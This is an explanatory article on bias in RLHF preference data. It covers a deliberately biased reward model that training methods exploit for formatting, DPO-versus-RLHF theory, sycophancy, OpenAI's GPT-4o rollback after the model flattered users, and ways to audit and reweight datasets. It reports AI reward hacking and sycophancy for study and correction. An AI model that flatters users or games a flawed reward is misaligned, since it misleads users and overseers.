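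If the score had depended only on formatting, a formatted answer would have been chosen nearly every time the model produced one. The rise was much smaller because the reward model also scored content, and probably because some prompts rarely lead to answers with bold text or lists. The shares also rose when the researchers removed all such formatting from the reward model's training data, so the added pairs don't explain the whole increase.

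The training experiments started from a different Llama model that used much less formatting. All three methods used the same doubly biased reward model to score responses. Offline DPO trained on the starting model's responses to about 60,000 prompts. Iterative DPO split the same prompts into three rounds of 20,000, generating new responses and updating the reference policy each round.

| Model | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, adjusted for length |
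|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |

After its first round of training, the iterative model used about as much formatting as the model trained with offline DPO on three times as many prompts. More data of the same kind therefore added little formatting, while new responses gave the policy more chances to exploit patterns that the reward model scored highly.

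The last column could mislead a developer because AlpacaEval 2 uses a GPT-4 model as its judge. When Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on pairs of answers that differed only in bold text, it preferred the bold version in 80% of pairs and the plain version in 1%, with ties in the other 19%. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the same formatting bias in the judge, though the models probably also learned to give better answers.

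The experiment compares the methods under unequal conditions. The reported KL coefficient was 0.1 for DPO and initially 0.01 for PPO, and iterative DPO could move further from the starting model because its reference policy changed each round. Another research group trained an iterative DPO model from the same starting point, with a different reward model and no deliberately added bias, and it used bold text in 41.5% of answers. Ordinary preference data can evidently produce as much formatting as the attack did.

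### Which method is more robust

In contrast to these experiments, *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows theoretically that DPO can fail even with unlimited accurate data and annotators who all share the same rewards. The proof applies to policies that can't represent every possible set of probabilities, which include all real language models. DPO then finds the closest fit the policy allows, giving more weight to the pairs that appear most often.

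In their example, responses 1, 2 and 3 have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy starts by choosing each a third of the time. The policy has only one adjustable number, so making response 1 more likely also makes response 2 less likely. Suppose nearly all comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. Response 1 usually wins, so DPO makes it more likely. At β = 5, the three probabilities become about 40%, 27% and 33%. Response 2, the best one, is now less likely than at the start, and the average reward has fallen from 2 to 1.94. RLHF with an accurate reward model would instead raise response 2 to about 37%.

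This sensitivity to pair counts is separate from the Borda effect described earlier, which arises only when annotators disagree. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds variables to the loss so the policy can move closer to the RLHF solution. In their tests on language models, AuxDPO matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, find that the winner depends on which model is the weak link:

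| What the models can represent | Result with unlimited data |
|---|---|
| Both the true reward and the best policy | RLHF and DPO perform equally well |
| The true reward but not the best policy | RLHF does at least as well, and sometimes better |
| The best policy but not the true reward | DPO does at least as well |
| Neither | No general winner, though online DPO can beat both |

The third row is plausible when the reward model is much smaller than the policy. InstructGPT used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy. With limited data, however, Shi and colleagues construct a case that favours RLHF. If only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward and there are $n$ samples, DPO's error is at least on the order of $d/n$, while a reward model fitted to use only a few features can achieve about $k\log d/n$. With 10 relevant features out of 10,000, the reward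 model's error is about 100 times smaller, ignoring constants.

The apparent conflict with the formatting study arises partly because "robust" has two meanings. Gopalan, Shi and their colleagues analyze how well each method serves the true reward when people's choices follow that reward. Zhang and colleagues deliberately skewed the reward, so the methods that pursued it most effectively also picked up the most bias. Offline DPO is therefore a particular concern when data coverage is uneven, while PPO and iterative DPO are a greater concern when the reward model is biased. No experiment discussed here varies both problems while holding the data and the distance from the reference policy equal, so it is too early to call either method more robust in general.

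### Testing the sycophancy prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the reward gap predicts which way behavior changes. They took questions containing a false suggestion and scored answers that agreed with the suggestion and answers that corrected it. They then split the questions by which kind of answer had the higher average score, and applied best-of-N sampling to a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher on average and decreased on the others.

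The result is informative because the reward gap came from answers one model wrote on instruction, yet it predicted selection among another model's ordinary answers. However, this experiment didn't test training. Shapira and colleagues also found that the second model was more sycophantic after PPO than before it. That finding is consistent with the theory but doesn't isolate the cause, because they compared finished models instead of varying the reward gap themselves.

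They propose to remove the effect by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief:

$$r_{\mathrm{corr}}(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda(x)\,A(x,y),\qquad \lambda(x)=\max\Big\{0,\;\beta\log\frac{m_1(x)}{m_0(x)}\Big\}$$

$A$ is 1 for agreement and 0 for correction, and the penalty applies only to prompts that contain a false belief. In the simple example, λ is 0.20 at every β, which cancels the reward gap and returns agreement to 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is the closest to the one from ordinary RLHF among all policies that don't increase agreement on a prompt. It should therefore disturb the other benefits of training as little as possible.

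The penalty only prevents the model from endorsing the false belief more often, so the model still endorses it in 30% of answers, far above the 0.6% that the target population's preferences would produce at β = 0.2. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt takes too much computation, so a developer would probably use one value for all of them, and the penalty would then prevent an increase only on average.

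The penalty also requires software that can detect when a user states or hints at a false belief and when the chatbot agrees with it. The chatbot could learn to exploit this software's errors, just as it can exploit a reward model's. If the software misclassified true beliefs as false, the chatbot would learn to contradict users who were right. Shapira and colleagues didn't test their penalty in training, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

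### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case in a deployed model is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI released it over April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

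OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have caused the sycophancy. It believed that the combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

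A hypothetical calculation shows how a new signal could have such a large effect. Suppose the main signal scores agreement with a false belief 0.5 lower than a correction, and the thumbs signal scores it 1 higher. Suppose also that the model starts out agreeing 30% of the time and that β = 0.1. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the combined gap is −0.2 and agreement falls to about 5%. If it has 40%, the gap is +0.1 and agreement rises to 54%. OpenAI hasn't published the actual weights or scores.

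OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the positive user results. If users tend to reward agreement, a test based on their reactions will have the same bias as a reward signal based on their ratings. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch.

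Outside accounts blame the ratings more than OpenAI does. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the thumbs system had weakened the main reward signal, whereas OpenAI attributed the weakening to the changes as a group. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* summarised the cause as overtraining on users' short-term reactions. Both readings are plausible, but OpenAI's longer account doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed, and no public experiment has repeated the training without them.

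The episode also differs from the examples above because a thumbs-up rates one response instead of comparing two. The ratings still resemble a skewed preference dataset. They came from users who chose to give them and who were judging answers to their own prompts, which is when Shapira and colleagues expect the preference for agreement to be strongest. OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, acknowledged another difficulty: no single default personality could suit all 500 million people using ChatGPT each week.

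## Auditing a preference dataset and correcting it

Recorded choices alone can't show that a dataset is biased. If agreeable answers win 55% of comparisons, the annotators may have been rushed, or the public may like agreeable answers. To tell which, a developer has to compare the main data with a more carefully collected sample, and plan most of this comparison before collection starts.

### Declare a target and keep records

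The developer should begin by writing down the target population and the reference procedure. The population might be adults in the United States who use the product, and the procedure might have them judge two responses side by side with time to check facts. The developer should also decide whether each message or each person counts equally. Choosing a target after seeing the results is risky because some population will usually match whatever the dataset contains.

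The next step is to log how each judgement came about:

| What to record | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|
| Tasks the queue offered, and those each annotator opened, skipped and finished | Skip rates by group and topic |
| Start and finish times, and the task's place in the session | Rushing and fatigue |
| Order of responses, formatting, instructions and interface version | Effects of position, layout and wording |
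| Pay rule, bonus and time limit | Whether choices change when pay or deadlines do |
| Every removal or escalation, with its reason and destination | Which topics lost prompts or went to different annotators |
| An anonymous annotator ID, and the chance that the task would be drawn | Each person's influence, and weights for later correction |

A developer that has to delete dangerous prompts can still keep their topic labels and a count, so that it knows how much is missing. With the annotator ID, it can also calculate a skip rate for each group of annotators, which OpenAssistant's public skip counts don't allow.

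### Randomise position and repeat some items

Randomising which response appears on the left also lets the developer measure position bias. Over many pairs, differences in quality cancel out, so annotators with no position bias would choose the left response half the time. Suppose that they choose it 55% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs

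$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times 0.5}+0.84\sqrt{0.55\times 0.45}}{0.05}\right)^2\approx 780$$

comparisons. The 1.96 sets the significance level, the 0.84 sets the 80% chance, and 0.05 is the distance from an even split. A 60/40 effect would take only about 190 comparisons, and a 52/48 effect about 4,900.

These figures assume independent judgements. If each annotator supplies $m$ judgements with a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the developer should multiply $n$ by $1+(m-1)\rho$. With 50 judgements each and a correlation of 0.02, the developer needs about 1,550 comparisons instead of 780.

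Repeating items shows how often annotators give the same answer twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

The suggested 15 to 20 repeats per annotator are too few to judge individuals. If someone gives the same answer to 80% of 20 repeated items, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points. Pooling the repeats of 100 such annotators reduces it to about 2 points, so repeats are more useful for measuring the stability of a whole dataset or topic.

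### Missing, constructed and stable preferences

An unstable answer may mean that the annotator had no preference to record. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine people's answers. They distinguish stable preferences from missing ones, where an annotator answers only because the task requires it, and from constructed ones, which the annotator forms on the spot from whatever stands out. They also allow for measurement artifacts, such as an annotator misreading the task.

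They propose four tests:

- **Repeat the item later.** A different answer suggests a missing preference.
- **Reword the question without changing its meaning.** A different answer suggests a constructed preference.
- **Swap the order of the responses.** A different answer suggests that the annotator is taking shortcuts.
- **Ask several questions about the same value.** Unrelated answers suggest that the annotator has no coherent position.

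They applied the first test to PRISM, whose participants scored responses out of 100. They found 44 cases in which someone had scored the same response to the same prompt from the same model at least 15 points apart, with an average gap of 35 points. They then classified each case by hand:

| Classification | Cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing preference | 25 | A routine reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
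| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Keep as training data |

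The classification depends heavily on the researchers' judgement. They treated a preference about a greeting as implausible, so they classified all 18 cases with generic content as missing preferences. But PRISM participants scored several models' responses together, so someone might reasonably score the same greeting differently depending on the alternatives.

It is also unclear how common such inconsistency is. Ghafouri and colleagues count 136 of 683 pairs as inconsistent (19.9%) in their main PRISM table, but 24,138 of 43,933 (54.9%) in an appendix that uses the same similarity threshold. The larger count may include different responses to the same prompt, which people have good reason to score differently. They also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, which is close to the higher rate and so may have the same problem.

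For the rewording test, Ghafouri and colleagues used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Seven pairs of prompts were similar enough to compare. They considered the prompts in three of these pairs equivalent, yet 16.7% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

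In the other four pairs, one prompt was supposed to be worse, and annotators rated it at least 15 points lower than the milder one 7.9% of the time. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse. Wording can matter a great deal, but seven pairs are too few to show how often it does.

### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm classification for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points. Their appendix points to smaller effects. They split the annotators at the median level of inconsistency, repeatedly drew panels of five from each half, and compared the panels' majority classifications with those from the full group.

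Keeping only the more consistent half of the annotators flipped 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and keeping only the less consistent half flipped 11. The 18.6% figure seems to add the two results, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. The analysis also doesn't report how many prompts would flip with a random split of the annotators, and some close ones probably would.

The 13-point figure is the gap between the two halves' average harm ratings (13.19 points), and the more consistent half rated harm higher. If the halves are the same size, removing one would shift the overall average by about 6.6 points.

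The measure of inconsistency has a more serious problem, because it doesn't use repeated or reworded prompts. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random prompts:

$$\text{inconsistency ratio}=\frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within a theme}}{\text{expected variance over random prompts they rated}}$$

Suppose two annotators' ratings of random prompts each have a variance of 1,000. One annotator rates five privacy prompts 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, so the variance is 800 and its ratio to the random-prompt variance is 0.8. The other rates them 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100, so the variance is 50 and the ratio is 0.05.

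The first annotator looks far less consistent but may just be distinguishing harmless questions about privacy from dangerous ones, since PluriHarms deliberately includes both. People who treat a whole topic as dangerous will get low ratios and high average ratings, which could explain part of the reported correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and harm ratings.

### The case for keeping undecided people

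Filtering may exclude people who are undecided for good reason, and the PluriHarms results support this concern. Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts, and people disagreed most about those in the middle and upper-middle of the harm scale. A thoughtful person could easily judge such a prompt differently on two occasions. Fitting safety models to each annotator's ratings also significantly improved predictions of those ratings, which would be hard to explain if the ratings were mostly noise.

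In an invented example, 30 of 100 annotators firmly consider a prompt harmful, 20 firmly consider it harmless, and 50 are torn and call it harmful 30% of the time. Of all the answers, 45% are "harmful". If the developer filters out everyone who is torn, that share rises to 60% and the majority flips, a preference displacement of 0.61. The developer also loses the information that the torn annotators leaned towards "harmless".

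Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency, so filtering out inconsistent people probably wouldn't disproportionately remove any one demographic group. But their results show that it would remove more people with lenient views. They also say that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, so carelessness doesn't fully explain them. They leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

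The objection is much weaker for people who repeatedly fail clear-cut attention tests. For contested items, keeping all of a person's answers and averaging them is safer. If a filter still seems necessary, the developer should publish the results with and without it.

### Keep a random slice for comparison

Throughout collection, the developer should create a small share of tasks through a separate random process. For these tasks, it draws prompts at random from the target's traffic and response pairs from the intended pair-sampling distribution, then assigns them to randomly chosen annotators who can't choose their tasks. The annotators need enough time and the tools to check facts. If the usual workforce differs from the target population, some of these tasks should go to people recruited from that population.

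The developer can then compare the slice with the main data, one feature at a time. Suppose that answers endorsing a false belief beat corrections in 1,100 of 2,000 comparisons in the main data, but in only 360 of 800 in the slice. The estimated displacement and its standard error are

$$\log\frac{1100}{900}-\log\frac{360}{440}\approx 0.40,\qquad \sqrt{\frac{1}{1100}+\frac{1}{900}+\frac{1}{360}+\frac{1}{440}}\approx 0.08$$

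The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.57, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. To look for the cause, the developer can reweight the main data to match the slice's mix of prompts and annotators. If the gap closes, selection bias is the likely cause. If it remains, the developer can have the slice's pairs labeled again with the usual interface, pay rules and time limits, introducing one condition at a time.

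A random sample contains few examples of rare features. If one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them in only 3% of pairs, the developer would need about 26,000 random comparisons to collect 780 such pairs. The developer can collect them with fewer comparisons by over-sampling them at a known rate, then giving them less weight when calculating overall averages.

### Find features worth comparing

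A language model can suggest features that developers did not think to test. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) gives a model pairs of responses with the recorded winner and has it propose principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model then votes on the pairs according to each principle, and the method keeps the principles that best reproduce the original choices.

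To look for biases, they generated 400 principles from 1,000 pairs and tested the suspicious ones on about 13,000 preferences from three datasets. The table shows how often each principle picked the human's choice on the pairs where it applied:

| Choose the response that… | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| has a numbered list | 73.4% | 62.3% | 71.6% |
| is overly long | 52.2% | 57.1% | 57.7% |
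| puts neutrality above information | Too few cases | 40.8% | 58.0% |

Movva and colleagues instead train a small neural network to find how paired responses tend to differ. A language model describes each difference in words, and a regression estimates its effect on people's choices, controlling for response length. Before anyone labels a pair, the developer can see which preferences the dataset could measure. In their comparison, this method found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as Findeis and colleagues' method. It detected Arena voters' dislike of safety refusals, which the earlier method missed.

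A later toolkit, *Feedback Forensics*, scores how strongly people's choices favour a trait. It multiplies the share of pairs in which the trait distinguishes the two responses by the trait's agreement with people's choices, scaled so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1. If a trait distinguishes the responses in half of the pairs and matches the human choice in 70% of those, its strength is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. On the MultiPref dataset, the strength for longer answers was 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert labels and 0.37 in each of two sets of non-expert labels, so the choice of annotators may affect how strongly a dataset favours length.

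These tools all find correlations. Findeis and colleagues warn that a principle can reproduce people's choices even if nobody used it, and that several different sets of principles may fit equally well. The tools also can't show whether the target population shares a preference, so their findings are best used as a list of features to check against the random slice.

Auditors can also check a dataset with a reward model, but the model can add its own bias. Djuhera and colleagues checked recorded winners with FsfairX, which has a strong bias towards bold text, so filtering by its scores could favour pairs that match that bias. A second reward model gave broadly similar results, but it could have the same bias.

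### Retrain without the suspect part

Even if the slice differs from the main data, the skew may not have changed a model's behavior. To find out, the developer can train one model on all the data, one without the suspect records, and one without an equally large random set of records. The third model shows the effect of having less data. The developer should use the same starting model and settings for all three, and repeat each training run several times because results vary. The developer should then test both the behavior in question and overall quality.

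In a related experiment, Movva and colleagues relabelled unsafe Arena votes. Swapping the winner and loser in only the 1,000 clearest cases raised the retrained reward model's safety accuracy from 8.9% to 46.2% (random guessing would score 25%). This is good evidence that a small, identifiable group of labels caused much of the problem.

Swapping labels changes a dataset more than removing them does, because it adds evidence for the opposite preference. The swapped labels also don't reflect what Arena's voters wanted, since most of them probably did prefer the unsafe answers. The developer is replacing the voters' choices with a safety rule and should document that as a policy decision.

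### Reweighting what the dataset contains

When the dataset has the right kinds of records in the wrong proportions, the developer can correct it with weights. In the earlier example of a chatbot's warm and plain styles, each context's weight is its share of deployment divided by its share of the dataset:

| Context | Share of deployment | Share of dataset | Weight | Records out of 10,000 | Weighted total |
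|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 60% | 30% | 2 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Coding | 30% | 65% | 0.46 | 6,500 | 3,000 |
| Emotional support | 10% | 5% | 2 | 500 | 1,000 |

During training, the developer multiplies each record's loss by its weight. The warm style's pooled win rate returns from 43.3% to 51.5%, as it would be in deployment. The price is precision, because uneven weights make the result depend more on fewer records. The effective sample size measures this loss:

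$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{10{,}000^2}{3{,}000(2^2)+6{,}500(0.46^2)+500(2^2)}\approx 6{,}500$$

For estimating overall averages, the 10,000 comparisons are therefore worth about 6,500 from a dataset with the right mix.

Inverse-probability weighting extends this idea to individual records. Each record gets a weight of $1/\pi_i$, where $\pi_i$ is its probability of entering the dataset, so a judgement with a one-in-four chance of inclusion counts as four. The task queue's logs can supply these probabilities. Without logs, the developer has to estimate them from features such as topic or length, and the quality of the correction depends on how well those features account for which records were included.

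*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) shows how much such an estimate can miss. In a study of language models' written reasoning, it compared a rate calculated only from correct answers with the rate for all answers. Weighting by the number of reasoning steps removed 23% of the gap, and a more flexible version removed 34%, so the number of steps evidently explained only part of the selection. Weighting annotators by age could likewise leave much of the bias in place if their reasons for skipping tasks have little to do with age.

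Weights can also correct for responses that came from an older model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model with importance weights, which give more influence to responses that the current policy is more likely to generate. As the policy moves further from the older model, the weights become more uneven, which reduces the effective sample size.

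### What weights can't recover

Weighting fails completely when some material has no chance of inclusion. If a safety filter removes every conversation about emotional support, the weight for that context is 10% divided by zero. The developer knows that the warm style wins 55% of everyday comparisons and 35% of coding comparisons, but has no evidence about the missing tenth. If $q$ is the warm style's win rate there, its overall win rate is

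$$0.60(0.55)+0.30(0.35)+0.10\,q=0.435+0.10\,q$$

The overall preference rate could be anywhere from 43.5% to 53.5%, so the developer can't tell which style people prefer overall. Two populations with opposite tastes in emotional support would produce the same dataset. A million more comparisons about coding and everyday questions wouldn't narrow the range.

Very rare material is almost as hard to correct for. Suppose that emotional support makes up only 10 of the 10,000 records and the other contexts are in the right proportion to each other. Each of those 10 records needs a weight of 100, and the effective sample size falls to about 925. Developers sometimes cap large weights to limit this loss, but capping restores some of the original skew.

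### Choosing a correction

The right correction depends on what the audit found:

| Correction | What it repairs | What it assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Wrong proportions of prompts, responses or annotators | Every relevant kind of record is present, and the logs explain the selection | Less precise estimates |
| New collection | Missing material and faulty procedures | The new procedure matches the declared target | Money and time |
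| Separate annotator models | Disagreements that pooling hides | Each person has stable tastes and enough recorded choices | Identifiers to protect, and a rule for combining people |
| Feature penalty | One known bias, such as a taste for length | Software can detect the feature, and the developer knows how much it should count | Loss of some genuine preferences |

Collecting new data is the only option in the table that can fill a gap or replace judgements that a bad interface distorted. The new dataset can be fairly small if it targets one fault. *RewardExplainer* (2026) first identified biases in three reward models. GPT-4o then rewrote losing responses to include a biased feature, and an AI judge kept only the pairs in which the original winner was still better. This produced 528 to 811 new pairs per model. Because AI systems wrote and checked these pairs, the data teaches the model to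 ignore a feature but doesn't show how much people care about it.

Movva and colleagues modelled annotators separately on only one feature, formatting. In the Community Alignment dataset, most people preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning each person's formatting preference from up to 16 conversations improved predictions of their other choices by up to 1.1%. Limiting the model to formatting avoids tailoring political answers to each user. A developer who wants one model for everyone still has to decide how to combine people's preferences, and a separate model of an annotator with no stable preferences would only fit noise.

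Feature penalties work best when the right answer is clear, as with the penalty Shapira and colleagues propose for endorsing false beliefs. They are harder to justify for length, because some of the preference for longer responses is probably genuine. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) cites earlier work in which people chose the longer response in 56–63% of pairs across open datasets. *Patterning in Practice* itself estimates how each training pair affects the reward model's biases, then reweights the pairs and retrains the model. The developer still has to specify how much the model should favour length.

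*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes a method that reduces a record's influence when the chosen response looks biased. The researchers simulated biased annotation and tuned the method on data with known correct answers, which ordinary preference datasets lack.

A cruder version of this correction can reverse a real preference. Suppose people genuinely prefer the longer response in 60 of 100 pairs, and the developer halves the weight of those 60 choices. The longer response then has 30 weighted votes against 40, so its share falls from 60% to 43%. To catch such mistakes, the developer should check every correction on a new random sample, because a correction tuned on one sample will usually look better there than on new data.
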